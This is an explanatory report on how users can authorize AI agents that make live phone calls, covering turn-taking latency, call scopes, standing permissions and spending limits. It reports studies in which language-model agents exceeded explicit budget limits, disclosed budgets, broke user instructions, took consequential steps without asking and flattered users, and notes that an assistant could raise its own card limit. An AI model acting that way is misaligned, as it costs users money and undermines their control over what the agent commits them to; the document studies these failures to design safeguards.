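# Authorizing live phone calls and real-time conversations by AI agents

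## Why can a live phone call not be approved in advance like an email?

A calling agent is an AI system that holds a live spoken conversation for someone else, usually by phone. The user is the person it calls for, and the called party is the person or business it calls. Google introduced an early and much-discussed example, Duplex, in May 2018, and by late 2026 several companies offered agents that phone restaurants, salons, car dealers and shops. An assistant that writes email can show the user a draft to read and correct before sending it. A phone call has no obvious point for this review, because the called party hears the agent's words as it produces them.

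One of the calls that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played at the launch of Duplex shows why it is difficult to approve a call in advance. In the transcript that Quartz printed, the agent asks a restaurant for a table on Wednesday the 7th. The hostess mistakes the date for the size of the party and asks whether it is for seven people, so the agent has to correct her and say four. She asks when, and the agent says Wednesday at six. She then explains that the restaurant takes reservations only for larger parties and that four people can simply come. With no table to book, the errand changes, and the agent asks how long people usually wait to be seated. The hostess asks which day, and when the agent says next Wednesday, she answers that it will not be too busy. The call ends without a reservation.

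The agent spoke six times on that call. The user could have written the first line in advance and supplied the facts for one or two others. But the second line responds to a mishearing, the fourth responds to a house rule that the user had no reason to know, and the last accepts an arrangement that the user never asked for. Pichai played recordings, and Quartz thought it likely that Google had picked them from many tests, so they are weak evidence of how well Duplex worked. The call is still a fairly ordinary example of how a phone conversation goes.

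A script that branches on each answer would have too many paths for a user to review before the call. If the called party can answer in three ways at each of ten points, the script has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths. It would probably still omit some misunderstandings, such as somebody hearing "the 7th" as a party of seven. Even a small change can be more than the agent can handle. *Google's human-like speaking AI will soon start booking restaurant, hair salon reservations* (The Mercury News, 2018) describes a demonstration that summer in which a reporter told Duplex that the day it wanted was full and asked whether the party of two could come the next day. Duplex could not follow the change and passed the call to a human operator.

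Google's example for its newest service, reproduced in Droid Life's *Your Pixel 11 and Gemini are Going to Make Calls for You* (2026), shows the same limit. A user asks the agent to phone a pizza place, add one pizza to her order and remind the staff to include utensils. Google's sample dialogue ends after the agent introduces itself. The user's request covers everything she could decide before the call. If the order has already left the shop, or the extra pizza needs a second payment, what the agent says next depends on what the employee tells it.

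### How a calling agent produces a reply

Most deployed spoken dialogue systems chain three programs together. A speech recognizer turns the other person's words into text, a large language model (the kind behind text chatbots) reads the text and writes a reply, and a speech synthesizer reads the reply aloud. A smaller component, the voice activity detector, uses the sound to detect when the other person has stopped talking and the chain should start. The paper *DuplexCascade* (2026) describes this arrangement as the usual one in practice.

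Duplex used the same sequence of components, but the middle one handled a much narrower range of conversation. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), the company's own announcement, explained that the system could not carry on a general conversation. Google had confined it to closed domains, meaning tasks narrow enough for its engineers to explore extensively. Its core was a recurrent neural network, a type of model that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of what came before. The network took in the speech recognizer's text, features of the sound, the history of the conversation, and parameters of the call such as the service wanted and the time of day. Google trained it on anonymized phone conversations. It trained the understanding model separately for each task, though the tasks shared one body of data.

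The earlier parts of a call matter because phone talk is often ambiguous. Leviathan and Matias gave the example of "Ok for 4", which can mean four o'clock or four people, and the sentence that shows which is meant may have come much earlier in the conversation. Background noise and a poor line make the speech recognizer's text less accurate, which makes the missing context harder to recover.

Much of the engineering in Google's Duplex went into timing. People expect an immediate answer after a simple "hello?", so Duplex then switched to faster, lower-confidence models. In extreme cases it skipped the recurrent network and used a cruder approximation, which brought the delay below 100 milliseconds. Elsewhere it inserted "hmm" and "uh" to cover its processing time, and Google found that a slower reply could even seem more natural after a really complex sentence. But in the extreme cases, Duplex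 spoke before its main model had processed the sentence, too quickly for a person to review the words first.

Leviathan and Matias wrote that the call "happens completely in the background without any user involvement," and Google did not regard the user's absence as a defect. They said the service could help hearing-impaired users and users who do not speak the local language. Some of these users could not have followed the audio even if Google had invited them to listen.

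A large language model in the middle of the chain can talk about far more than restaurant tables, but the steps still run one after another, so the delays of recognition, reasoning and synthesis add up. *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) notes that the reply often starts far later than the fraction of a second that human conversation requires. *X-Talk* (2025) examined where the delay arises, in tests with five seconds to a minute of incoming speech. If the recognizer works while the other person is still talking, it adds very little delay, even after a long speech. Most of the remaining delay comes from the language model composing its first sentence and the synthesizer voicing it.

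A fast calling agent starts speaking once it has one sentence, when the rest of its reply may not exist yet. It may therefore have no complete draft to show for approval, as an email assistant would.

Newer designs shorten the path further. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025), a test framework for systems that listen and speak at the same time, describes two alternatives to the chain and reports that all three designs are in use. A unified model takes in sound and produces sound with very little text in between. This often reduces delay and gives better control over intonation, but the model costs more to train and developers cannot easily swap one part for another. Hybrid systems attach audio components to a text model and let a supervising program pause, stop and resume speech. The chain is easier to inspect, although a recognition error carries through to the reply.

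The choice of design makes a real but limited difference to approval. A chain produces the text of each sentence shortly before the sound, so another program could check it before it is spoken, even if no person could. A unified model may leave no such text to check. Some chains are also moving toward units smaller than a sentence, which a user could hardly approve. *DuplexCascade*, for example, cuts long turns into short chunks and processes them one after another so that it can listen and speak at the same time.

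### How long the other person will wait

On a live call, an approval step would have to fit into the short pause before a reply. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages from around the world. The mean gap between question and answer was 208 milliseconds, according to a later review, *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were quickest on average, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers slowest, at 469.

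That study worked from video and counted nods and audible breaths as responses, so phone calls make a better comparison. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, report that the average gap between speakers in sixteen calls between American friends was between 345 and 456 milliseconds, depending on how the software detected speech. In telephone conversations about scheduling travel, the nearest thing in this literature to booking an appointment, the average was 380 milliseconds in English, 363 in German and 389 in Japanese. In their own analysis of 348 phone conversations, the second person began before the first had finished in about three out of ten changes of speaker. A later study of 24 languages by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, summarized in *Human turn-taking development*, gives a shorter average gap of 59 milliseconds.

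People can reply quickly in conversation only because they plan ahead. Composing a sentence from scratch takes well over a second, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, so a speaker has to start while the other person is still talking. A human assistant who phones a restaurant for an employer therefore can't get each reply approved either, and barely has time to review her own words. The employer relies on the instructions given beforehand and on the assistant's judgment.

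People also read meaning into a longer gap. Levinson and Torreira report that pauses of 700 milliseconds or more tend to go with refusals and other unwelcome answers. In one phone call they cite, a man asked whether someone would be in the office on Monday, heard nothing for two seconds, and answered "Probably not" himself. Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, recorded the electrical brain activity of people listening to short dialogues. Compared with an equally quick "yes", a "no" after 300 milliseconds produced a response typical of unexpected words. After a full second the difference was gone, which the researchers attributed to listeners having learned that a slow answer is more likely to be a "no". The awkwardness described in *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* is relevant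 to calls to businesses, because whoever answers is usually talking to a stranger.

People do recover from single delays. *Video Consultations Between Patients and Clinicians* found that participants tolerated lags of up to about 200 milliseconds, while lags of about 500 milliseconds or more led to silence and to people talking over each other. In 122 of 151 such cases, one speaker stopped after a syllable or two and the conversation quickly resumed. But more than half of the cases occurred in four consultations, where problems typically took longer to sort out. All of this evidence comes from conversations between people. Someone who knows that the caller is a machine may be more patient, or may hang up sooner.

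These gaps can be compared with the time a user would need to review a turn. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* measured silent reading at 252 words a minute and speech about familiar topics at 175. *Video Shows Google Duplex Making a Real Restaurant Reservation* (2018) gives an example of turn length, with the transcript of a call a reporter filmed in November 2018 as Duplex reserved a table for two at Cafe Prague in San Francisco. The call took 12 turns and about 37 seconds, and the agent's turns averaged eight words.

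Suppose a call has 20 turns, ten of them the agent's. Each turn is eight words long, and the gap between turns is 380 milliseconds, as in the English travel calls. The user needs 1.9 seconds to read each reply and an assumed two more to decide and tap a button.

| Part of the call | Ordinary call | User approves each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Talking, 20 turns | 55 s | 55 s |
| Ten gaps before the agent's replies | 4 s (0.38 s each) | 39 s (3.9 s each) |
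| Nine gaps before the called party's replies | 3 s | 3 s |
| Total | 62 s | 97 s |

The figure of about 62 seconds for the ordinary call is realistic, since the Cafe Prague booking would last about as long if it ran to 20 turns at the same pace. Approval lengthens the call by more than half, which a patient person might tolerate. The ten silences are a greater problem because each lasts almost four seconds, which is ten times the usual gap and more than five times the length at which pauses start to be associated with refusals.

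Approving each line in advance would still take too long under other assumptions. Even if the user decides instantly, reading the line takes 1.9 seconds, and a person reads only one or two words in 380 milliseconds. The estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that the user never corrects a line and has heard what the called party said. A user who follows the call by transcript must read that as well, which can add as much as two seconds each time. Hesitation sounds can cover a short delay, but the called party would soon tire of them if they had to fill four seconds ten times. People do accept an occasional announced wait, such as the "can you hold?" of any office call, and an agent can use it for one important decision.

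### When a spoken "yes" takes effect

Even if the user could read instantly, a call would still differ from an email because a spoken "yes" takes practical effect when the other person hears it and acts on it. An email draft has no effect on anyone until the user sends it. It can sit overnight, and if the user deletes it, the recipient never learns that it existed.

In the Cafe Prague call, the hostess had a table to hold by the sixth of the twelve turns. She had repeated the party size, day and time, and only a name and the goodbyes remained. A commitment is anything said on the call that the called party may rely on, such as a booking, an accepted price or a consent. Whether such words also legally bind the user is a separate question, but either way the restaurant has one fewer table to offer that evening.

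To undo a commitment made on a call, the user has to call again and cancel, and the other person may already have relied on it. A restaurant, for example, may have turned away another party. Information disclosed on a call cannot be taken back at all. This hardly matters for a first name, such as the "Anna" that Duplex gave a restaurant hostess, but it would matter for a date of birth or a card number.

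A user can approve an email in advance because there is time to review it between writing and sending, even though a sent email is no easier to take back than spoken words. On a call, the agent composes and speaks its words at nearly the same time. It can recover some of that time for review by making a provisional agreement and telling the other party that it depends on the user's later confirmation. For example, the agent could ask a restaurant to hold a table until the user confirms, if the restaurant is willing to do so.

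### From Duplex to the services of 2026

Calling agents spread slowly at first. In November 2018, Google released its calling agent Duplex to selected Pixel phone owners in San Francisco, New York, Atlanta and Phoenix. On 6 March 2019, it began extending Duplex to all Pixel phones in 43 US states, as Huffman (2019) announced in *Book a table with the Google Assistant across the country*.

On 16 July 2025, Google began offering all users in the United States a search feature that makes phone calls for them. *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search* (Stein, 2025) describes how it phones local businesses, such as pet groomers and dry cleaners, to ask about prices and availability. According to Google's help page, these calls do not create a booking, so the user still decides after the call, much as with a draft email. By 25 November 2025, a related feature was phoning shops in the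 United States about stock and discounts (Google, 2025).

Pixel's "Call for Me" followed on 24 September 2026. According to Oberoi (2026), in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*, it was an early preview for paying US subscribers to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, on Pixel 11 phones with the test version of Google's phone app. In November 2026 Meta made phone calls available to paying subscribers of its agent Muse, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026). The cheapest plan cost $20 a month and Muse could phone only businesses in the United States, according to Tom's Guide in *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*.

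Since the user cannot approve the agent's sentences in advance, the call has to be controlled in other ways, and there are four candidates. Before the call, the user can set a call scope, which covers whom to call, for what purpose, and what the agent may say and agree to. The service can set hard limits on what the agent may agree to without asking the user, whatever the called party offers. During the call, the agent can ask for a decision or for a human to step in (an escalation), and a human can replace it as the speaker (a takeover). Afterwards, the user can check the call record (the audio, transcript and summary kept from the call) and try to repair what went wrong.

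## What can the user settle before the agent dials?

A user who cannot approve each sentence can still decide beforehand what the call is for and what the agent must not do. The brief has to be fairly complete, because on several services the voice agent begins the call knowing nothing else. ClawCall places calls for other AI assistants, and its instructions to them, reproduced in ClawHub's *ClawCall*, compare two briefs. With "Check on my appointment", the voice agent gets stuck as soon as a receptionist asks whose appointment it is or what date it is for. The better brief names the doctor's office, the patient and the appointment time, Tuesday, March 30 at 2:30 p.m. It also offers Wednesday or Thursday afternoon if the office needs to reschedule, and tells the agent to hang up if nobody answers.

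### The parts of a call scope

Services use different names for this information and seldom ask for all of it. Eight pieces of information cover most calls, and the table lists them for an invented example, the garage call, in which a user wants a garage to repair her car's brakes.

| Part of the call scope | The garage call |
|---|---|
| Number to call | The garage's own number, which the user has checked |
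| Purpose | Book a brake repair |
| Facts the agent may disclose | The user's name and number plate; no card details |
| Acceptable outcomes, best first | Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday |
| Hard limit | At most $350 in total |
| When to ask the user | Before agreeing to any extra work |
| When to hang up | The garage is closed, or only voicemail answers |
| How long the permission lasts | One call, by Monday evening |

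If the number is wrong, the agent may tell a stranger whatever the user has allowed it to share. Sidekick, Tabflows' assistant for medical clinics, never guesses a number. Staff type it in and check it again before the call, according to Tabflows' *How to use Sidekick to place a phone call*. ClawCall instead has assistants look up a business's number themselves and ask the user only when in doubt, such as when there are several plausible locations or conflicting numbers. Meta's Muse picks the business, finds the number and chooses which details to pass on, according to Tom's Guide. Someone who has used the same garage for years might be annoyed if the agent booked another one.

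Tabflows recommends giving the agent one goal per call and only the facts that goal requires. A pharmacy may need a patient's name and date of birth to find a refill, but it does not need the rest of the chart. Sidekick's voice agent receives only the "call card" that a staff member has reviewed, and it cannot see the chart or the earlier chat. Disclosure is therefore the easiest part of the scope to settle in advance, since an agent cannot read out a card number it never received. The $350 limit in the garage call is harder to protect because the agent must know the figure to apply it but may not share it with the garage.

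Most errands have more than one acceptable outcome, and the agent needs to know which the user prefers. Tessl's *Phone Call*, a set of calling instructions for AI agents, includes a sample brief that lists preferred times for a restaurant table: 7:00, then 7:30, then 6:30. If the restaurant has none of these, the agent asks which times are free and says it will call back. Without an order of preference, the agent might take 6:30 because the restaurant mentioned it first.

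A hard limit can be ambiguous if it doesn't say whether tax is included. If the garage quotes $320 and then adds 10 percent tax, the bill comes to $352. A limit of "$350" might allow that quote, but "$350 in total" rules it out. The instruction to ask about extra work applies even when the price is within the limit. If the garage quotes $280 for the brakes and offers to replace a worn hose for another $60, the agent still has to ask, although the total is only $340.

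The call also needs a time limit. Tessl's instructions limit calls to ten minutes unless the user or the assistant changes the maximum. In the call to a Volvo dealership that Engadget described, Muse waited on the line for 15 minutes, so a ten-minute limit would have ended the call during the wait. Bland, a company that can place calls for Muse, allows calls of up to 60 minutes on its paid plan.

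### Forms and plans

Google Search collects the scope through a form. A user who searches for auto repair, for example, can tap "Have AI check pricing" and enter what she needs and when. Google then phones several nearby businesses and emails her their quotes, which takes about 30 minutes. By submitting the form, she agrees to let Google share its details, which may include her name. The form doesn't need a price limit or a rule about extra work because these calls never book anything. For calls to shops about products, Google asks a few questions that depend on the product.

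Duplex did make bookings, so the user had to specify beforehand what they would accept. When VentureBeat tried it in November 2018, the Google Assistant asked for the party size, date and preferred time. It then asked for a backup range, such as 6 to 7 p.m., in case the restaurant could not offer that time. After taking a phone number, it showed the place, date and time for the user to confirm. VentureBeat later added that human operators made some of these calls, including the one it filmed at Cafe Prague, so the same details were enough for a human caller.

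A fixed form suits errands that its designers anticipated. Services that accept almost any errand often have an assistant draft a plan for the user to approve. AI Rudder (2026), the company behind the calling service CALL-E, claims in a press release that each call goes ahead only after the user approves "that exact plan". Under the company's earlier instructions, in the version in ClawHub's *Phone Call*, the assistant plans the call and, if the user has asked for one, places it immediately. The instructions forbid a second confirmation in between, so the user has approved the errand but may not have seen the plan. If the assistant wrote down the wrong Tuesday, she might find out only after the garage had booked it.

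The newer instructions in skills.sh's *calle* ban the old planning and calling commands. They also state that installing the software does not authorize any call, and that a request for a test call authorizes only that call. These instructions are consistent with the press release, but neither document is independent evidence of what users see. Hai Call, which is still in testing, also shows a plan and waits for a "yes", according to the short product listing *Hai AI phone call assistant* (Foroudian, 2026).

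The approval screens differ in how much the user can change. Tessl's instructions produce a card with options to approve or deny the call, and a user who wants a change has to deny it and explain. Tabflows' card lets the user edit the number, objective and background information directly. ClawCall's instructions had no approval step when ClawHub ran an automated review of them. According to the review, an assistant could dial without a final confirmation of the number, the task, the spending limits or the commitments it may make. The review covered only the instructions and involved no calls, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

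### Permission for one call or for many

Users can let Muse carry out tasks other than purchases without asking and choose how long that permission lasts, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). Purchases need approval every time. A separate program, Sentinel, determines whether an action that Muse proposes goes ahead, stops or goes to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). When Muse places calls through Bland, a permission can persist for a task, a site or future actions. Bland tells users who want to confirm each call to change their settings, so two people with the same agent may have very different control over its calls.

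Meta's distinction between purchases and other tasks is hard to apply to phone calls. If an agent agrees to a $340 repair, the user expects to pay for it, but no money moves during the call and the agent never opens a checkout page. If the software treats the call as an appointment, a standing permission for appointments might cover the repair. Setting a price limit in the brief for each call is safer than relying on the software's classification.

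The usual argument for standing permission is that people stop reading requests when they get too many. Techlicious cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission requests. Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue". But most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone does not prove that users were careless. A calling agent also needs to ask only once before each call, while a coding agent can ask many times in one session, so someone who delegates two calls a week is unlikely to tire of the requests.

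Approving each call therefore seems manageable for most individual users. Standing permission makes more sense for repeated calls that commit the user to nothing, such as asking a pharmacy every month whether a refill is ready. Even a single approval can become outdated if the call happens much later. Foroudian reports in *Call4me automates outbound phone calls* that users of that service can schedule calls up to 60 days ahead. By then the car's owner may have sold it, which is a good reason to give every permission an end date.

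### Incoming calls

The caller chooses the subject of an incoming call, so the user cannot state a purpose or rank the outcomes beforehand and can only set standing rules. PhoneArena's *This MVNO, powered by T-Mobile, clones your voice* describes REALLY Clone, an agent in beta from a US mobile company that runs on T-Mobile's network. Users choose which calls the agent answers, which it screens and which go to voicemail. They also set their available hours and name the callers who always get through.

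These rules mostly determine who reaches the user, and they leave open what the agent may tell a caller or agree to. ClawCall's settings for incoming calls are more flexible. The user must provide a greeting and written instructions, and can also add a number to which the agent may connect the caller. A cautious user could tell the agent to take messages, give out no personal information and agree to nothing.

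Limits on incoming calls should probably be stricter than limits on outgoing ones. When the agent dials a number that the user has checked, it has some reason to think it has reached the garage. When someone phones and claims to be the garage, the agent has only that person's word and a displayed number, which fraudsters can fake. Suppose the real garage rings back on Wednesday to say that the brake discs are worn and the repair will now cost $420. The user authorized one outgoing call by Monday evening, so that permission does not cover this conversation. The agent should take a message or put the user on the line.

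### The questions nobody foresees

The main objection to a call scope is that no one can foresee every question. In the garage call, the user allowed the agent to share her name and number plate, but the garage will probably also want a phone number in case the repair takes longer than expected. She may not mind sharing it and may have forgotten to include it. In ClawCall's example, the receptionist asks for the patient's date of birth, which was not in the brief, and the agent has to call again.

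*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studies how delegation to AI agents goes wrong. It does not cover phone calls, and much of its material concerns programming. The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They drew up 23 categories of failure, defined as an agent handling a task in a way the user did not expect. A language model searched all the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 95 percent of the model's labels were correct, but it had missed roughly a third of the failures.

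Some of these failures look like gaps in the scope the user set. The agent worked outside the task in 7.5 percent of the instances and took a consequential step without asking in 4.2 percent. But in 13.0 percent it broke an explicit instruction, and in another 11.5 percent it departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. A longer list of instructions would do little to prevent these last two kinds of failure. The percentages describe what people chose to post on Reddit and are not intended as estimates of how often each failure happens.

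The second part of the study, conducted in July and August 2026, is more relevant to the objection. Seventy-three experienced users each described one occasion when an agent had let them down. Each then read scenarios for five of the 23 categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. The occasions they recalled covered only 14 categories, but at least some of the people who read about each category had experienced something like it. The clearest example is flattery and excessive apology, which nobody had mentioned unprompted but 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced.

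The figure of 14 is less striking given that each person had to describe only one occasion and just 36 gave a specific failure. The contrast still suggests that people recognize a problem more easily than they recall it. For a call scope, this favors a form with specific questions, such as "May the agent give your phone number?", over an empty box where the user writes limits. Participants also expected more serious failures, including consequential steps taken without asking, to be harder to notice. This result is tentative because only 14 to 17 people rated each category, but it is a concern for a user who is not listening to the call.

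One way to meet the objection is for the user to give the agent ranges instead of single values. Suppose the garage has eight hourly slots a day and each has a one-in-ten chance of being free. A user who insists on one particular slot has a 10 percent chance of getting it. If she accepts any slot on Tuesday, the chance that at least one is free rises to 57 percent, and with all three days it reaches 92 percent. These figures overstate the benefit because they assume that the slots fill independently, when a garage that is full on Tuesday is often full on Wednesday too. Even so, a range removes many of the cases where the agent would have to improvise. Ranges work for dates and prices, but they don't help when the user has left out a fact the agent needs.

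The assistant can find some of the missing facts by asking questions before it dials. ClawCall directs assistants to look up public information themselves and to ask the user for private details and decisions. They should anticipate identity checks, fees and requests for payment. They should also limit their questions, because a user who has to answer 20 may as well make the call. Mittal and colleagues recommend, but did not test, "dry-runs", which preview the whole task so that the user can correct the agent's understanding. Before the garage call, a program could play the receptionist and ask whether the user will wait while the garage does the work, or which number the garage should ring.

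The agent still needs a default for unexpected questions, and the safest is not to agree to anything outside the scope. In ClawCall's example, the agent tells the receptionist that it does not have the date of birth and will call back shortly. When an assistant calls several businesses at once to compare them, ClawCall requires each brief to forbid commitments unless the user has expressly allowed them. The agent also asks how long the business can hold an offer without payment.

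With this default, someone else may take the slot before the second call, and a busy receptionist may not want to talk to a machine again. The agent also has to recognize when it is about to agree to something. If the garage says "So we'll do the hose as well, see you Tuesday," replying "Great, see you then" accepts the extra work. Refusing by default is still the best of the three replies for a really unexpected question, because the user does not have to predict it.

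### Why permissions for software do not cover speech

The call scope described so far is private to the user and her agent, so the garage cannot see it. Research on authenticated delegation aims to let the other side check what an agent may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digitally signed credential that identifies the agent, the user and the permissions she has granted. The credential builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards for granting access and logging in. OAuth already lets a user give an application access to her calendar, for example.

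South and colleagues argue that instructions in a prompt are a weak way to limit an agent, because the agent may not follow them and the service it deals with never receives them. In one of their examples, an agent logs into a telemedicine portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to use everything in the patient's record, but the agent cannot process video, so it writes a diagnosis without seeing a specialist's video assessment. A credential that stated this limitation would have let the portal request a human review. For purchases, they suggest storing the card with the booking service and enforcing the spending limit there, so that the agent would not have the card number and could not exceed the limit.

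Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that a fixed list of permissions does not suit agents, because they can come up with actions that nobody listed. They treat each delegation more like a term in a contract, with conditions such as an expiry time that the system checks whenever the agent acts. If one agent passes work to another, the second agent's permissions must be narrower. This could be useful for phone calls, because an assistant such as Muse may hand the errand to a separate calling service, and the Monday deadline and $350 limit should go with the errand. However, Ibrahim and Li designed and tested their system for access to resources such as documents, with rules like letting an agent edit proposals but not budgets.

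Software permissions work because a program can detect a distinct action and stop it before it takes effect, which is hard to do with speech. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes browser permissions that let the user allow one action at a time or all actions on a site. Even with the broader permission, Claude asks again before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information into a page or grants an authorization.

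Placing a phone call is a distinct action too, so software can ask for approval before the agent dials. After that, everything the agent says goes over the same line, so a system that checks only whether the agent may use the phone can't distinguish "Good morning" from "yes, replace the hose". Even checking the words is not always enough, since "okay" may mean "I heard you" or "I accept", depending on what the garage has just said. The receptionist has no credential to inspect and hears only a voice claiming to speak for a customer. She could send the user a link to confirm the price, and an ordinary software permission could then apply to that step.

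## What may the agent agree to, and how can that limit be enforced?

Suppose the garage quotes $320 for the brakes and the agent agrees. The receptionist then adds a $45 fee for disposing of the old parts, which brings the bill to $365. If the agent says "no problem," it would be accepting a bill $15 over the user's limit. Permission to place the call doesn't prevent this, so the service needs a way to limit what the agent agrees to during the call.

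### From asking a price to waiving a right

The table ranks the things an agent can say roughly by how firmly they commit the user, from statements with no lasting effect to those that are hard to take back.

| What the agent does | In the garage call | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | "How much would new brakes cost?" | Nothing |
| Discloses a fact | Gives the user's name and number plate | Nobody can undo it, though it may not matter |
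| Requests a hold | Asks the garage to keep Tuesday at nine free until noon | Nothing, if the hold lapses at noon |
| Books | Takes Tuesday at nine | A second call, early enough |
| Accepts a price | Agrees to $320 | A second call, and perhaps a dispute if the garage has ordered parts |
| Gives payment details | Reads out a card number | A refund or a new card |
| Consents to terms or waives a right | Agrees that the garage is not responsible for items left in the car | The garage's consent, or a dispute |

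Disclosure is hard to place in this order because its importance depends on which fact the agent shares. The facts the agent may share therefore need their own list, as in the call scope.

A booking can also commit the user to more than it seems to. If a restaurant mentions that it charges $25 a head for not turning up, an agent that takes the table accepts that charge too. If a garage asks, "Shall we take the wheels off and have a look?", a yes could authorize an hour of labor. The agent needs to judge what a yes would lead to, and the wording of the question may not make that clear. Whether the user would legally owe the money is a separate matter.

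Services differ in what they let an agent agree to. Google's search feature only asks questions. Its newer Call for Me can also book, confirm and manage appointments, according to *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold* (Lilly, 2026). It can ask a shop to put an item aside, and in Google's pizza example, which Droid Life reproduced, the user later gets a message that the restaurant has added the extra pizza. Someone has to pay for the extra pizza, so the agent has in effect accepted a price, possibly without hearing it.

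### Writing the limit into the model's instructions

The easiest way to set a limit is to write it into the text that the language model reads before the call, for example "Agree to at most $350 in total, including all fees." An instruction can express almost any limit, including vague ones such as "ask before extra work", and it adds hardly any delay. But the limit holds only if the model follows the instruction.

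*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models comply with price limits, though in written negotiations rather than phone calls. The models bargained with each other over real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. The seller's model received the retail price and an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer's model received the retail price and its user's budget, with instructions to get the lowest price it could, reject any deal over budget and not reveal the budget unless necessary.

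Nine models negotiated with one another as both buyer and seller, across 50 products and five budgets. For a product with a retail price of $1,000 and a wholesale cost of $700, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560. No sensible deal exists at $560, so that budget tested whether the models would walk away. Another model, GPT-4o, read each exchange and decided whether the buyer had accepted. Negotiations that reached 30 rounds counted as failures.

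| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller went below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The weakest models exceeded their budgets most often, but o3, the best negotiator overall, still did so as a buyer more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. The overall rates understate the problem for a user with a tight limit, because all the violations came from the three budgets below the retail price. If the five budgets tested count equally in the totals, the rate across those three was about 5 percent for o4-mini and nearly 20 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The garage call resembles these cases because the garage is asking for more than the user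 allows.

Even a 3 percent rate may be acceptable if the worst result is an extra $15, but it is much less acceptable if the agent can agree to a $2,000 repair.

The experiment also revealed problems that a price limit does not address. Many buyers disclosed their budget when sellers asked for it. Some sellers then raised their offers toward that figure, even when it was above the retail price, and the buyers accepted. Zhu and colleagues found this by reading a sample of the conversations, so they have no rate for how often buyers disclosed their budget. Every model except the two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 sometimes paid more than the retail price when its budget was generous.

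Buyers with plenty of money also tended to take the first offer within their budget. The average discount varied by almost 9 percentage points across budget levels. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models bargain harder on a low budget, which may be partly right. But some of the difference is built into the design, because a buyer who can spend only $850 on a $1,000 product has to get a discount or break the rules.

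A more capable model saved its user a little money. When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, three weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more as buyers than DeepSeek-R1 did. On a $320 repair, 2 percent is $6.40. The comparison covers 39 products and budgets on which every pairing reached a deal. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive real estate dominates the percentages, and they may not apply to negotiating with a garage.

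Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a larger market, in which agents for invented customers search for businesses, question them, sometimes negotiate and then buy. The models strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a business that replied quickly could beat one with a better offer. An assistant that phones four garages could make the same mistake and book with whichever answers first. ClawCall's rule against making commitments on comparison calls without the user's express permission would guard against this.

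Both experiments used text only and had an AI agent on each side. A receptionist may be easier to bargain with than a model told to maximize its profit, or she may have fixed prices and no interest in bargaining. The models in the price experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately did little to improve the instructions, so a well-built service in late 2026 could do better. A phone call also adds mishearing and pressure to answer quickly. The results are a reason not to rely on instructions alone, but they don't predict how often a calling agent will overspend.

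### Keeping the card number from the agent

A service can also withhold a card number, a login to the user's bank, or anything else the agent would need to carry out a forbidden act. Unlike an instruction, this limit does not depend on the model's judgment.

Google's Call for Me cannot complete financial transactions or share sensitive health information, and the user has to step in for both, according to Chen (2026), in *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling*. The agent does not pass on card numbers but may give the user's name and contact details, according to Finance.ua's *Google расширяет Gemini для звонков в магазины и рестораны*, a Russian-language report based on CNET's coverage. Google also bars emergency calls, political messages, unsolicited telemarketing and calls on behalf of a business, a government agency or the police.

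These bans stop some errands halfway. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant that has a table half an hour later than the user wanted. Whether the agent may take it depends on the brief the user approved. If the restaurant wants a deposit, the user has to deal with it herself because the agent cannot pay. The health ban could be more inconvenient, because a clinic's receptionist will often ask what an appointment is for, and a user who delegated the call may have to join it to answer.

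Dialfetch, a calling service for AI assistants, likewise states that its agent will not read out or collect full card numbers, passwords or Social Security numbers. If the agent's brief contains these details and the model is only told not to disclose them, the protection again depends on the model following an instruction.

A virtual card is a middle option. *Privacy.com*, Anthropic's directory entry for a payment service that its assistant Claude can use, describes cards that have a spending limit and work only once or only at one merchant. The user could have the assistant create a single-use card with a $350 limit for the garage, and the card should then decline a $365 charge. But the entry also lists a tool that changes a card's limit. An assistant with access to that tool could raise the limit on its own, so the user would have to withhold the tool or require her approval each time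 it is used.

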